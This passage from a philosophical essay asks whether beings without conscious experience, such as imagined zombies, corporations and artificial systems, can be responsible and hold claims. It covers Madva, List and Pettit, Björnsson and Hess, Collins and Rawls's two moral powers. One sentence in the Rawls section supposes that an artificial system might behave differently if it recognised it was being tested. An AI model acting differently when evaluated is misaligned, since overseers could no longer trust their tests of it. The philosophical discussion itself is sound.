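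Madva objects to the second premise. Zombies can make the same sounds and movements as we do, but whether they can forgive people or resist temptation depends on whether these things involve feeling. He imagines Zed, a friend who has occasional spells as a zombie. During one spell, Zed tells you with tears in his eyes how deeply sorry he is for something he did. You later learn that he felt nothing at the time. You would probably feel cheated and want to have the conversation again, and Madva doubts that Zed apologised at all.

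This is a good example, but it concerns actions whose purpose is partly to express a feeling. Theft does not have to express anything. If Zed had spent the same spell emptying your bank account, after planning it carefully and knowing it was wrong, you probably wouldn't forgive him when you learned that he had felt nothing. So even if a zombie can't apologise, it may still be able to do the things for which people owe apologies.

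Madva would point out that Zed is normally conscious. He distinguishes what it takes to be a responsible agent from what it takes to be responsible for a particular act. A driver absorbed in conversation may run a red light without noticing, and we can blame her for not paying attention. It doesn't follow that we could blame a being that had never been aware of anything. Madva thinks responsible agents must be *capable* of both access and phenomenal consciousness, although they don't need a particular feeling each time they act. Semler's argument is also about this capacity, so examples of people acting without awareness can't prove her right.

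But the distinction also makes Madva's view harder to defend. If Zed is fully responsible for a theft he commits while feeling nothing, his feelings at other times must contribute to his responsibility. They may have taught him what it means to hurt people. Yet a zombie that had learned the same lessons without feeling anything would behave the same way, so we would need to know why it matters how the lessons were learned.

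Madva's other example is Vera, who acts like everyone else but feels pleasure when people blame her and pain when they praise her. He thinks we should resent her less for her failures and admire her more for her successes. This seems right if being good is a struggle for her. But Vera is supposed to function exactly as we do, so she tries just as hard to avoid blame, even though she enjoys it. Madva admits she may be hard to conceive of. If we imagine her being tempted to misbehave because she enjoys being scolded, we have changed how she functions as well as how she feels.

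Madva makes a stronger case about the role of emotion in human beings. Levy himself has written that we can't reason without it. When we decide what to do, we have far too many options to consider them all, and emotions make a few stand out and influence our choice between them. Levy calls these influences valenced signals, because they mark an option as good or bad, and says that we may experience them as hunches or gut feelings. Madva asks whether the signals would still matter morally in a being that could never feel them. He points out that search engines also narrow down our options, but nobody owes them gratitude.

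But a search engine also lacks most of Semler's other capacities, and Levy can agree that human agents need these signals while denying that anyone has to feel them. Madva accepts that this doesn't refute Levy. He thinks both sides ultimately rely on intuition. Levy argues that experience can't matter because it makes no difference, while a follower of Strawson thinks it must make a difference because it obviously matters. That may be true of the zombie in general, but the thefts and broken promises suggest that our intuitions about feeling are stronger for some actions than for others.

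### Morality without minds

Semler and Levy keep the ordinary requirements for responsibility and argue that a being without feelings could meet them. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders made a more radical proposal, which they called "mind-less morality". They count anything as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can adapt the rules by which it changes. An agent is a moral agent if its actions cause moral good or evil, even if it has no beliefs, intentions or feelings.

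By this definition, a dog that learns to pull children out of a river is a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders separate accountability, which for them means being the source of the good or evil, from responsibility, which also requires the right intentional states. They therefore don't conclude that we should praise the dog as we would a lifeguard. Véliz rejects the separation because she thinks that to identify someone as a moral agent is to treat them as open to praise and blame.

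One could use the words either way, and a term for systems that do harm without anyone intending it is useful. But the new term doesn't help the machinist. Tracing the harm to his employer tells him where to direct his efforts to stop it. He also wants to know whether his employer has treated him with contempt, and Floridi and Sanders's moral agents need not have any attitude towards him. Semler's agents do have attitudes, so her argument is the more serious challenge to the view that responsible beings must be conscious.

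### What blame and punishment could still do

If the machinist decides that Madva is right, he can take the objective attitude toward his zombie employer and still get much of what he wants. A court could make the employer pay. The threat of a fine would deter him as well as anyone, since he is disposed to avoid losing money. A fine can change what a company does for the same reason. A prison sentence would stop him from cheating his other workers for a while. Madva agrees that praising and blaming zombies might remain useful for controlling their behavior, though he thinks morality would not require us to do so for their sake.

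Strawson thought this kind of usefulness was the wrong sort of basis for blame as we ordinarily understand it, since we blame people because of how they have treated us. McGeer (2014) nevertheless reads Strawson's defence of responsibility as consequentialist, justifying our practices by their effects. If that reading is correct, a follower of Strawson has some reason to ask what blaming a zombie would achieve before ruling it out.

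Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing your freedom is a punishment only if you value freedom. This is plausible for a machine that would behave no differently in a cell than anywhere else. But the zombie employer would hire a lawyer, appeal and count the days until his release. Whether he values his freedom depends again on whether valuing requires feeling. Véliz also worries that, in practice, blaming algorithms would let the people who design and use them escape responsibility. That is a good reason to be careful about blaming tools, but the zombie employer has no designer or user who could escape responsibility in this way.

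Punishing the zombie would fail to serve some purposes of punishment. If wrongdoers deserve to suffer, no sentence could give him what he deserves, because he cannot suffer. Semler accepts that praise meant to make somebody happy would also be pointless, but she thinks a zombie could still be praiseworthy.

Forgiveness is less clear. For Strawson, asking for forgiveness is partly admitting that the other person could properly resent the attitude you showed, and partly rejecting that attitude for the future. The employer could sell the boat, pay what he owes and admit that he had treated the machinist as if he didn't matter. He could also have a firm intention to keep paying, and would act on it. The machinist might accept all this and still wish that the employer had felt sorry.

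## Can a corporation do wrong, and can it be wronged?

Unlike zombie employers, companies are real, and they break promises every day. Most philosophers who write about companies doubt that they feel anything. A company may therefore be the nearest thing in ordinary life to a wrongdoer without conscious experience, but only if "the company stopped the pension" means more than "some managers stopped the pension".

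Sceptics say it doesn't. As Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm describe the sceptical position in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, individuals design a company's procedures and agree to act on the results, and only those people's choices matter morally. On this view the machinist should direct his complaint at the managers, because the company's name is just a convenient label for a large number of people.

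### A committee that overrules its majority

Christian List and Philip Pettit argued against this view in *Group Agency* (2011). They think some organisations form judgements and pursue goals of their own. Part of their case comes from a voting puzzle. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit credits the puzzle to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, and one of his examples is a court of three judges deciding a contract case. The same puzzle could arise in a three-member committee deciding whether the company owes the machinist his pension.

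The committee agrees that the company owes him the money if and only if it made him a binding promise and stopping the payments would break a promise of that kind. Ann thinks the promise was binding, but that a clause about hard times lets the company stop paying. Ben thinks that stopping would break such a promise, but that the manager who signed the letter had no authority to make one. Cal thinks both conditions hold.

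| | Was there a binding promise? | Would stopping the payments break it? | Does the company owe him the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Cal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (2–1) |

Each member is consistent. Ann and Ben each reject one of the conditions, so they should both reject the conclusion. But the majority verdicts in the bottom row contradict one another. The committee accepts both conditions and accepts that together they settle the matter, but it rejects the conclusion. This happens because a different pair of members accepts each condition, and only Cal accepts both.

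The committee could restore consistency by letting its votes on the conditions decide, in which case the company has to pay. Or it could keep its verdict on the money and overturn its verdict on one of the conditions, for example by declaring that there was never a binding promise. Either way, it has to take a position that two of its three members reject. Pettit concludes that a group can guarantee either that it follows its members' views on every question or that it is consistent, but not both. Requiring unanimous votes would avoid the contradiction, but then the group could rarely decide anything.

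The committee can't avoid this problem by voting only on the money and never discussing the reasons, because it will have later cases to decide. If it ruled in March that such letters are binding, and in June that the clause about hard times doesn't excuse the company, then its answer to the machinist in September is already fixed, whatever most of its members think by then.

In another of Pettit's examples, three workers who own their firm consider giving up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one. If the firm decides by these votes, it will make a sacrifice that all three workers oppose.

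These cases show that you can't work out a group's view on a question just by counting its members' views on it. They don't show that the group has a mind, because the members' votes and the rule for combining them still determine the result. Members can also exploit the rule. If Ann mainly wants to save money, she can pretend to doubt that the promise was binding. That condition then fails, and the committee finds that the company owes nothing. To understand this result, you need to know why Ann voted as she did, and explaining it by what the committee believed would hide her motive.

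List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a more general argument that doesn't depend on voting:

1. We can't make sense of what some organisations do unless we treat them as agents with beliefs and goals.
2. If we have to credit something with a property in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property.

Economists explain what firms do by assuming that they pursue profit, and political scientists often model the Cold War as a game between two strategic players, the United States and the Soviet Union. The usefulness of such explanations gives us a provisional reason to think that some organisations really are agents. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on similar grounds. List doesn't extend this argument to every crowd. We gain nothing by treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent, and even workers on strike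 are usually just individuals acting together.

Ann's trick shows that looking at individuals sometimes explains a decision better. But suppose a company contests every pension claim for thirty years, while all its original managers and clerks retire and new ones take over. "It pays only when a court makes it pay" explains this much better than biographies of its staff would. For List, an agent is anything that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on those goals in light of what it represents, none of which requires feeling.

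A dog is an agent too, but we don't hold dogs responsible for what they do. List adds that a responsible agent must be able to judge right and wrong and respond to that judgement, have the information it needs to do so, and control its choices. A company with an ethics committee and a working complaints procedure might qualify.

List repeats Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures, but nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the disaster. If only individuals can be responsible, some of the responsibility appears to be missing. List doesn't think this proves that the company was responsible, since a hurricane can also cause enormous damage for which nobody is to blame. But unlike a hurricane, a ferry company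 can respond to reasons and change its procedures. Blaming the company also needn't excuse the people who carried out its decisions, authorised them or designed its procedures.

### Guilt without feeling guilty

Strawson thinks that when we blame someone, we expect a response from them, and many of his followers think this response includes guilt. If they are right, a company that can judge that it did wrong may still not be fully responsible if it cannot feel guilt.

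In *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) try to show that a company could meet this demand. They imagine Acme, a chemical manufacturer that aims to be profitable and environmentally responsible. Acme's aims and its assumptions about the world form what they call a rational point of view, a fairly coherent set of commitments from which someone can work out what Acme should do. Its directors can reason from these commitments without sharing them. For example, a board of keen environmentalists might conclude that profit is more central to Acme than the environment, and vote to drop the environmental goal.

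A competitor accuses Acme of polluting a river. Acme investigates, finds that the charge seems true, and adopts the official position that it is responsible. It reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and starts preparing an expensive clean-up. Nobody at Acme has to believe that the company did anything wrong. Employees who think the whole thing is a mistake can carry out the clean-up as they would any other policy.

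Acme may be doing more than protecting its image. Björnsson and Hess point out that a company can have a standing policy of apologising and paying compensation whenever it finds that it has done harm. It then pays without anyone calculating whether the payments are good publicity. The policy may have started as a public relations exercise, but human guilt may also have evolved because it was useful to our ancestors.

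Guilt also keeps people's attention on what they did. Acme can do the same through training, promotions and penalties, and by giving more authority to employees who are good at spotting wrongs. Björnsson and Hess call the result a "moral equivalent" of guilt. They leave open whether it is the same emotion, because they think only its effects on attention and motivation matter for responsibility.

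Björnsson and Hess don't think that a responsible agent must be able to feel pain. Some people will object that guilt has to hurt, because otherwise the wrongdoer hasn't really taken in the victim's anger. Björnsson and Hess add that a company that tries to change its values will face internal conflict, which disrupts its work and which it wants to avoid, and that this can satisfy the angry person as well as pain would. This seems too quick, because someone who wants a wrongdoer to suffer wants something bad to happen to it, and theories of welfare disagree about whether anything can be bad for a being that feels nothing. Their main reply, that pain isn't required, is stronger, because Acme, like the zombie employer, could still honestly admit to its victims what it did and give them their money.

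Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost*, goes further and argues that a company can be a moral agent in Kant's demanding sense. Kant thought moral agents act on principles that everyone could follow, and treat people as ends rather than merely as means. Hess considers three versions of this standard. The easiest only requires a company to act this way, for instance by never making a promise it doesn't intend to keep. The next requires it to give itself such principles and follow them out of respect for the moral law. The hardest requires it to use, to the extent necessary, the kind of insight people get from empathy. Hess thinks a company can meet all three without being conscious.

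Björnsson and Hess claim only that if a company can have its own beliefs and goals, it can also have its own equivalent of guilt. They accept that some readers will find the idea of a guilty company so absurd that they decide companies don't have beliefs either. Those readers still need another explanation of how a company can pursue a plan that none of its members believes in.

### Does a company borrow its conscience?

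When Acme notices that it has done something wrong, somebody at Acme has usually noticed first. That person can presumably recognise wrongs partly because she has felt guilt and sympathy. So perhaps Acme has no moral abilities of its own and merely uses its employees'. Hess's third standard invites this objection, because a company can get insights from empathy only if somebody in it has empathy. LeBar (2019) stresses that, on Björnsson and Hess's own view, the collective itself must have the abilities of a moral agent, and it isn't enough for its members to have them.

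Björnsson and Hess reply that a person's decisions also depend on processes that are only part of her. A complaint affects her only when it registers with the parts of her brain that evaluate what she does, but we blame her and not those parts. The comparison is imperfect because directors, unlike brain regions, are people we could blame instead. But we often hold two agents responsible for the same act, as when one person hires another to do something wrong, so Acme and its directors could both be to blame.

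List considers a similar worry, that an organisation responds to moral reasons only because some of its members do. He says that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole responds to them, however it does so internally. He acknowledges that an artificial system has no members to rely on and would need another way to respond to moral reasons.

In *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, Collins argues that a complex machine could meet List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility, but that blaming it would be a mistake because it can't suffer or feel remorse. She therefore adds the condition that a blameworthy agent must be able to feel that it has done wrong. She thinks companies get their capacity to feel from their members.

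According to Collins, a company can meet this condition because an employee can have the feeling on its behalf. She must have it within her role, because of her role and while performing it, and she must be taking the company's point of view. If a pensions officer goes through the files and realises with a sinking feeling that "we" have cheated these men, Collins would say that the company feels remorse and that the feeling occurs in the officer.

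This gives companies feelings without supposing a giant corporate mind. But the argument for requiring feeling depends on the example of the machine. Someone who agrees with Semler that a being without experience could deserve blame will say the same about a sufficiently capable machine, or will say that existing machines lack some ability other than feeling. Collins answers the second response by arguing that if a company can understand that it did wrong, it is hard to deny that a machine could. She has less to say to someone who accepts that we could blame the machine.

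If a company can be responsible only because it has conscious members, as the objection claims, then ordinary companies are not examples of responsible agents without any consciousness in them. A defender of the consciousness requirement could say that a responsible agent must either be conscious or have conscious parts. But that weakens the usual requirement that the agent itself be conscious, which Acme doesn't meet.

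The objection also wouldn't show that a being with no conscious parts can't be responsible. Whether it can depends on what the members contribute. Suppose zombies took over every job at Acme. They would find the same evidence, hold the same votes and clean up the same river. The company would be just as responsible as before if the human employees had contributed only their ability to recognise wrongs and act on them, but not responsible at all if their feelings were essential. To decide which is right, we would have to return to the arguments about whether blame requires feeling. Ordinary companies wouldn't help either side, because the people in them have feelings.

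### Anger without sympathy

On 9 April 2017, David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, was seriously injured while being forcibly removed from a United Airlines flight. The airline at first tried to blame him. The next day, people mentioned the airline on Twitter 1.2 million times, 11 times as often as on the day in March when it barred two girls from a flight for wearing leggings. Morrison and colleagues find it most striking that United's denial of responsibility made people so angry. People may also rage at a hurricane that destroys their house, but the lack of an apology doesn't make them angrier.

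In 2007, the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner reported a survey of the beliefs behind such reactions. More than 2,000 people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a chimpanzee, a robot and God, on 18 mental capacities. The answers varied mostly along two dimensions: experience, which included hunger, fear and pain, and agency, which included planning and self-control. People saw the baby as high in experience and low in agency, and God as the reverse. They thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for doing wrong, and they were more reluctant to harm characters with more experience.

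That survey didn't include a company, but in 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural various sentences about one sounded. People found it much more natural to say that a company wanted or intended something than that it was feeling joy or pain. It also sounded fairly natural to say that a company was upset about something, but odd to say that it was *feeling* upset. If people see companies as having agency but little experience, that would explain why Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier found in *Corporations are Cyborgs* that companies evoke anger but not sympathy.

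Not everyone makes this distinction so sharply. Björnsson and Hess cite research in which people in some cultures were considerably more willing than people in others to say that companies have feelings. They also cite a suggestion that people who say this are really thinking of the employees.

Somebody who feels no sympathy for a bankrupt company may have correctly noticed that there is nobody to pity, or may be overlooking a victim very unlike a person. Asking more people wouldn't tell us which. But the results suggest that our confidence in blaming companies gives us little reason to think anyone can wrong them.

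### A promise to a firm

To test whether anyone can wrong a company itself, we need a case where breaking a promise to it would benefit everybody in it.

Suppose a landlord promises a small printing firm that it can keep its workshop at the same rent for ten years. The firm's three owners are its only workers. After a year, the landlord wants to turn the workshop into a café. If she evicts the firm, it will have to close, but a larger printer nearby will hire all three owners at much better pay and look after their customers just as well. Each owner would privately be delighted by this, but wrongly believes that the other two love the firm. So at the board meeting they reason from the firm's aims, as Acme's directors do, and vote to hold the landlord to her promise. She evicts the firm anyway. Has she wronged it?

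One answer is that our duties to a firm are really duties to the people in it. Collins quotes a version of this view from Adam Lovett and Stefan Riedener, who think people have an interest in taking part in successful group action. They think that to respect this interest, we have to keep our promises to organisations as if the organisations had moral status.

The three owners were entitled to decide what happened to their firm, and the landlord took that decision away from them. They can complain about this even if they end up richer, just as you can complain if a friend sells your sofa for a good price without asking. But if all three had privately told the landlord that they were glad to go, they would have little to complain about, even though the firm's official position would still be that she had broken her promise.

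List would say that the firm has no claim for its own sake. In his view, companies can have only derivative rights, which protect them for the sake of others. A university, for example, needs the right to own buildings, hire staff and make contracts in order to do work that benefits society. Similarly, it would be hard to run a business if landlords could ignore a lease whenever they thought the tenants would be better off elsewhere. So there may be a good reason for a rule that makes the landlord keep her promise, even if keeping it in this case would benefit nobody in the firm.

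List thinks that a being matters in itself only if it has consciousness or the potential for it. His argument for this is weaker than his account of derivative rights. He chooses consciousness because all humans have it, companies lack it, and it leaves room for other animals to matter. This is a sensible way to make our existing convictions consistent, but it gives no reason to accept one of them, that companies don't matter in themselves.

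He has more evidence that companies are not conscious. According to some scientific theories, consciousness requires a system to integrate large amounts of information through rapid internal feedback, as a mammal's cortex does, and no existing company does anything similar.

In *Zombies Incorporated*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Theoria*, the philosopher Kenneth Silver gives companies a much higher status, on a par with individuals as both moral agents and moral patients. He addresses people who already believe that companies are agents, which have goals, reason about how to achieve them and act on their values. Each of these abilities is enough to make a being matter morally under some theory of moral status. Silver also thinks we are badly placed to judge whether a company is conscious, because it is so different from us. If he is right, eviction might wrong the printing firm by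 ending its projects, whatever its owners privately want.

Silver's view is less extreme than it sounds, because he says that companies may not deserve many of the rights that humans value. He also seems right that anyone who bases moral status on goals or reasoning will find it hard to exclude companies. But you can believe that companies are agents without basing moral status on those things. Hess (2013) argues in *If You Tickle Us* that even very sophisticated moral agency does not make a company a person with the rights and protections usually reserved for humans. And the difficulty of knowing what a company's experience would be like isn't evidence that it has any.

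*Zombies Incorporated* argues in the opposite direction from Silver:

1. We owe an important kind of moral concern to any agent with the same sort of psychology as a human.
2. We don't owe companies that kind of concern.

So companies are not agents of that sort. The paper treats its second premise as more certain than any philosophical theory that conflicts with it. It explains the premise by arguing that companies, like philosophical zombies, only mimic agents. They are therefore at best "notable" rather than "respectable", so we may let our own interests determine how we treat them. Blaming a company, or showing it some consideration when little is at stake, can still be useful because it may help the company behave better. On this view, the landlord may have a reason to keep her promise to the firm, but that reason comes from what is good for people.

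The second premise is easy to accept, since few people would compare closing a subsidiary to killing someone. But companies differ from people in more than their lack of experience. Owners can merge a company with its rival, or keep it on paper for years while it does nothing. These differences might also explain why closing a company seems so much less serious than killing a person, so the premise doesn't show that companies would need experience to matter.

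Collins takes a position between Silver's and List's. She thinks companies and other groups can have a few moral rights of their own, for the same reason they can be blameworthy. Suppose a university falls in the international rankings. A lecturer who privately doesn't care about rankings might still feel humiliated when she does her job and sees things from the university's point of view. Collins thinks this humiliation belongs to the university. If the humiliation supports a right not to be gratuitously shamed, the university holds that right, and the justification for it doesn't depend only on the interests of individual people.

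An obvious objection is that only the lecturer feels anything, just as only she moves her mouth when she speaks for the university. Collins agrees that there is only one feeling, but she thinks humiliation also includes caring about the rankings, and that the university does this caring. So neither the whole emotion nor the right based on it belongs to the lecturer as a private person.

It is hard to believe that the lecturer's burning face is bad for the university and not for her. Even if Collins is right, her view doesn't give moral status to anything without experience, because she assumes that only sentient beings have rights that don't depend on the rights or interests of others, and argues that groups can be sentient through their members. She also doubts that a group's emotions could justify political rights such as free speech or a vote.

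On her account, the printing firm has a right based on its feelings only if one of the owners can feel the eviction as an injury to the firm while acting for it. If all three are secretly delighted at the board meeting, there may be no such feeling for a right to protect. They could still write to the landlord on the firm's behalf and demand compensation for the broken promise. But if the landlord paid, the money would go to the firm and then, when it closed, to the owners, who were already better off without it, so it is hard to see what the firm itself would get back.

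## Does the ability to act morally give a being claims of its own?

Suppose the zombie employer pays the machinist everything he owes and goes back to running an honest business. A supplier takes the employer's deposit for a new lathe, learns that he feels nothing, and keeps the money. If the employer is capable of doing wrong, has the supplier wronged him by keeping the deposit?

The ability to act morally doesn't automatically give a being claims of its own. An employer's duty to pay a machinist's pension gives the machinist a claim, but it doesn't tell us what anyone owes the employer. Infants have claims without having duties. To show that a being can't have duties without claims, we need a reason to think that whatever makes it capable of having duties also gives it claims on others.

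### Kant on dignity

Kant held that we must never treat rational beings merely as means to our ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with a horse and a taxi driver. You can use either to get across town, but you must use the driver in a way he could agree to, for instance by paying the fare. On Kant's view, you must respect the driver's "humanity", by which Kant meant abilities such as setting his own goals and governing his behaviour by reason, not his membership of a species.

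Kant also distinguished dignity from price. In a passage McManus quotes in *Kant’s Theory of Human Dignity*, Kant says that things that serve human needs have a market price, but only morality, and "humanity insofar as it is capable of morality", has dignity. He thought that moral agents make the moral laws they obey, since these laws bind an agent only because his own reason would lay them down. In Kant's ideal community, the "kingdom of ends", everyone bound by the laws has an equal share in making them.

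Bader argues in *The dignity of humanity* that dignity is therefore a status, not a kind of value. Having it puts a being in the group over which our principles must be universalisable. If the employer is in that group, the supplier must be able to will that everyone, including the employer, act on the principle of taking deposits and delivering nothing. He can't, because nobody would then pay deposits.

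None of this mentions experience, though Kant may have assumed that anything that reasons is conscious. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The value of autonomy and the foundations of ethics* quotes a 1784 lecture in which he said that rational beings are ends in themselves because they have freedom, and that reason is only a means. Some interpreters think that, for Kant, being free means deliberating as if the choice is yours, which the employer does whenever he makes up his mind. Others think that Kant's freedom belongs to a reality we can't observe. In that case, we couldn't tell whether the employer was free, any more than we could with the machinist.

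### Rawls's two powers

The American political philosopher John Rawls kept much of Kant's view but tried to separate it from Kant's theory of freedom. In *Political Liberalism*, he argued that free people will always disagree about religion, morality and the nature of persons, so the basic rules of their society should rest on ideas that all reasonable citizens can accept. He meant his description of a citizen to be one of these ideas.

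Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, explain that Rawls's citizens have two "moral powers":

- **A capacity for a sense of justice.** A citizen can understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act on them because they are fair. The machinist uses this power when he votes for a road toll that will cost him money, because he thinks drivers should pay for the road.
- **A capacity for a conception of the good.** A citizen can form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. The machinist uses this power when he decides, after forty years of putting work first, to spend his retirement looking after his brother.

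Rawls thought that citizens need both a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Without a sense of justice, they wouldn't recognise other people's claims, and without a conception of the good, they would have no aims to advance by cooperating. Anyone who has both capacities to a minimum degree is a full and equal member of society in questions of justice. A judge with an exceptional sense of fairness is no more a citizen than anyone else, just as a point near the centre of a circle is no more inside it than a point near the edge.

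Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a being with no experience could have both powers, and would then be a person with claims of its own. Their subject is artificial systems, but they do not think any current one has both powers, or that future systems will develop them without deliberate design. They think today's language models analyse moral questions well but act on the answers too inconsistently. They call the idea that such systems could pursue a conception of the good over a lifetime, as people do, "presently fanciful".

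### Does a sense of justice have to be felt?

A follower of Rawls could give a quick argument for Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's conclusion. Theories on which desire or understanding requires feeling are controversial, so they can't be part of a definition meant to avoid controversy. They think this argument is correct but too easy, since Rawls might have taken it for granted that citizens feel things. So they look at what each power does in his theory.

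A being may not need feelings to know what fairness requires and apply it to a case. It is harder to see how a being without feelings could act *from* justice and not merely in line with it. Rawls drew this distinction because he worried about people who cooperate only while it suits them. For example, a religious group might support freedom of worship while it is a minority and abandon it on becoming the majority. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say the problem with such a group is that its commitment depends on the balance of power, not that its members lack the right feelings. A being without feelings could keep to fair terms whether it was in the majority or the minority. Researchers could test an artificial system by simulating votes that put it in each position, although it might behave differently if it recognised the test.

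Reliability doesn't seem to be enough for acting morally. A shopkeeper who is always honest because he fears hell is reliable, but he isn't acting from justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Kant's remark that we can't be certain even of our own motives to argue that we shouldn't demand that other beings prove theirs. This is a fair point about proof, but it doesn't explain what acting from justice is. A better answer is that the shopkeeper refrains from cheating because of the punishment and not because of the customer. If Semler is right that responding to moral reasons doesn't require experience, a being without feelings could also be moved by one of these considerations and not the other.

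### Can it have a conception of the good if nothing feels good?

The second power looks harder to have without feelings, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a being without experience could have a conception of the good by devoting itself to learning or to helping the needy. They compare such a being to an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't care whether she is happy. A Rawlsian state couldn't deny that she has a conception of the good.

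But unlike the being, the artist has a happiness to disregard. If nothing can be good or bad for the being, its "conception of the good" may be no more than a spreadsheet cell labelled "my good". Theories of welfare differ on whether anything can be good or bad for such a being. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also have a reply that doesn't depend on welfare. Rawls thought citizens had claims because they could choose their aims, revise them and take responsibility for them. He said the strength of people's desires doesn't determine the weight of their claims. A man who is miserable without expensive wine isn't entitled to a larger income than a man content with water. Rawls thought citizens were owed things useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities and money, and a being without feelings could use these too.

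This reply works because having a conception of the good is different from having a good. A hermit who gives up everything for a god who doesn't exist is badly mistaken about what is good for him, but the state should still let him live as he chooses. Yet he is mistaken only about *which* things are good for him, whereas a being without welfare would be mistaken in thinking that anything was. We may also respect the hermit's choice partly because his life will go worse if we interfere. On Rawls's theory, choices deserve respect regardless of feelings, but someone who doubts this will want a further reason.

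A related objection is that nothing can be good for this being, because what is good for you must be able to engage you, as Railton holds, and nothing engages a being that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar respond that the objection is motivated by opposition to paternalism. They argue that philosophers shouldn't tell people that something is good for them when it means nothing to them, and so shouldn't tell this being that its chosen aims aren't good for it. This reply is rather weak, because ignoring the label in the spreadsheet isn't paternalistic. Unlike a spreadsheet, the being can defend and revise its aims, but the dispute is about whether this gives it authority over its own good. Their stronger reply is that a pursuit might engage a being by fitting its other values, whether or not the being feels anything.

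### Should citizens have to be sentient?

We could avoid these conclusions by adding a third condition, that citizens must be sentient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who use "sentience" to mean experience of any kind, oppose adding this condition for several reasons.

One objection to requiring citizens to be sentient is that it would make politics depend on a doctrine that reasonable people may reject. Even if everyone agreed to the requirement, they would still disagree about which beings met it, because they hold different theories of what sentience is.

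They also argue that the condition lets a tiny difference in experience decide a being's whole standing. If a being with both powers got an upgrade that gave it as much experience as a shrimp and changed nothing else, it would go from having the standing of a chair to being a full citizen. Requiring more experience than that would mean drawing an arbitrary line. If rights instead increased with the degree of experience, people with unusually faint feelings would be second-class citizens. The state would also have to examine its citizens' inner lives, which would be insulting even if almost everyone passed.

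The shrimp example is less of a problem than it looks. The right to vote also arrives all at once, on a person's eighteenth birthday. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would say that the voting age at least roughly tracks an ability voters need, whereas experience adds nothing to a being's ability to cooperate. That is true, but sentientists think experience matters because it makes a being someone we can owe things to, not because it helps the being cooperate.

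Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's most powerful argument is about fairness. Suppose beings without experience have worked alongside humans for years, kept the law and helped to make everyone richer. The humans then keep all the proceeds, on the grounds that their colleagues don't *really* understand justice. But those colleagues understood enough to do the work and keep the rules. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that these can't be terms of cooperation, because they allow one side only to contribute while the other takes everything.

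A farmer also keeps the whole harvest, although his horse pulled the plough, but the horse never agreed to any terms and can't hold back for the sake of fairness. A being with the two powers can pass up chances to advance its own aims because taking them would be unfair to others. If the others then refuse to do the same, it is natural to say they have cheated it. This seems to be the best reason to think that a being that owes things must also be owed things, and it applies to the supplier who kept the deposit. A sentientist can reply that you can cheat a vending machine with a foreign coin and wrong only its owner. But the machine has no terms of its own to keep, so the comparison isn't very close.

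### Citizenship and moral status

Even if the fairness argument succeeds, it may show less than Howells-Whitaker and Lazar want. They acknowledge that Rawls's definition isn't a complete theory of moral status, since he thought we owe animals compassion although they aren't citizens. But they also say that a being with the two powers would share our moral status and we would have no choice about whether it deserved respect.

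That conclusion is hard to draw from a definition meant to leave open what persons are. Rawls wanted people with different outlooks to be able to agree on how to settle questions about votes and taxes. Reasonable people disagree about whether a being without experience matters for its own sake, so a theory designed to avoid taking sides in such disputes can't establish that it does. Leaving out the sentience condition isn't neutral either, because someone convinced that the being is no more a subject than a calculator would have to share political power with it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can answer that the two powers already explain why citizens can cooperate, so anyone who wants to add another condition has to justify it. This is a reasonable defence of the being's political standing, but not of the claim that it matters in itself.

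A company such as Acme, the chemical manufacturer, can conclude that it has treated a town unfairly, and can change its own aims. If that is enough to have both powers, Acme seems to be entitled to a vote, but almost nobody believes it is. One could answer that a company's aims aren't a view of what makes life worthwhile, or that giving Acme a vote would count its shareholders and employees twice. But anyone who gives the second answer accepts that a being might have both powers without having all the political rights that people have.

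Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept something similar about artificial persons. They compare four responses to the possibility that a being without experience could meet Rawls's definition:

- **Revise:** add a sentience condition and try to keep the definition politically neutral.
- **Reject:** give up on neutrality and adopt a contested theory of persons that excludes such beings. One of the two briefly defended this option in 2023.
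- **Extend:** give such beings the same rights and duties as human citizens.
- **Rethink:** accept that they are persons, but work out afresh what they and humans would owe one another.

They think all four may be defensible, but tentatively favour *Rethink*. They say *Reject* is more coherent than *Revise*, but that it gives up Rawls's way of handling deep disagreement just when people are starting to disagree deeply about AI. *Extend* ignores how different artificial persons might be. If a voter could make a thousand copies of itself before an election and merge them afterwards, it would be unclear what "one person, one vote" meant. Rawls also assumed that people are roughly equal in power and depend on one another, which gives them a reason to accept fair terms. A being that could copy itself and survive indefinitely might not need others' cooperation.

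This is sensible, but it would leave us knowing that artificial persons had claims without knowing what most of those claims were.

### Humans without the two powers

Some people with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to understand fair terms of cooperation. A woman might laugh at music and cry when she is hurt, but never have either of Rawls's two moral powers. If full membership requires those powers, she has a lower political standing than a zombie that has them.

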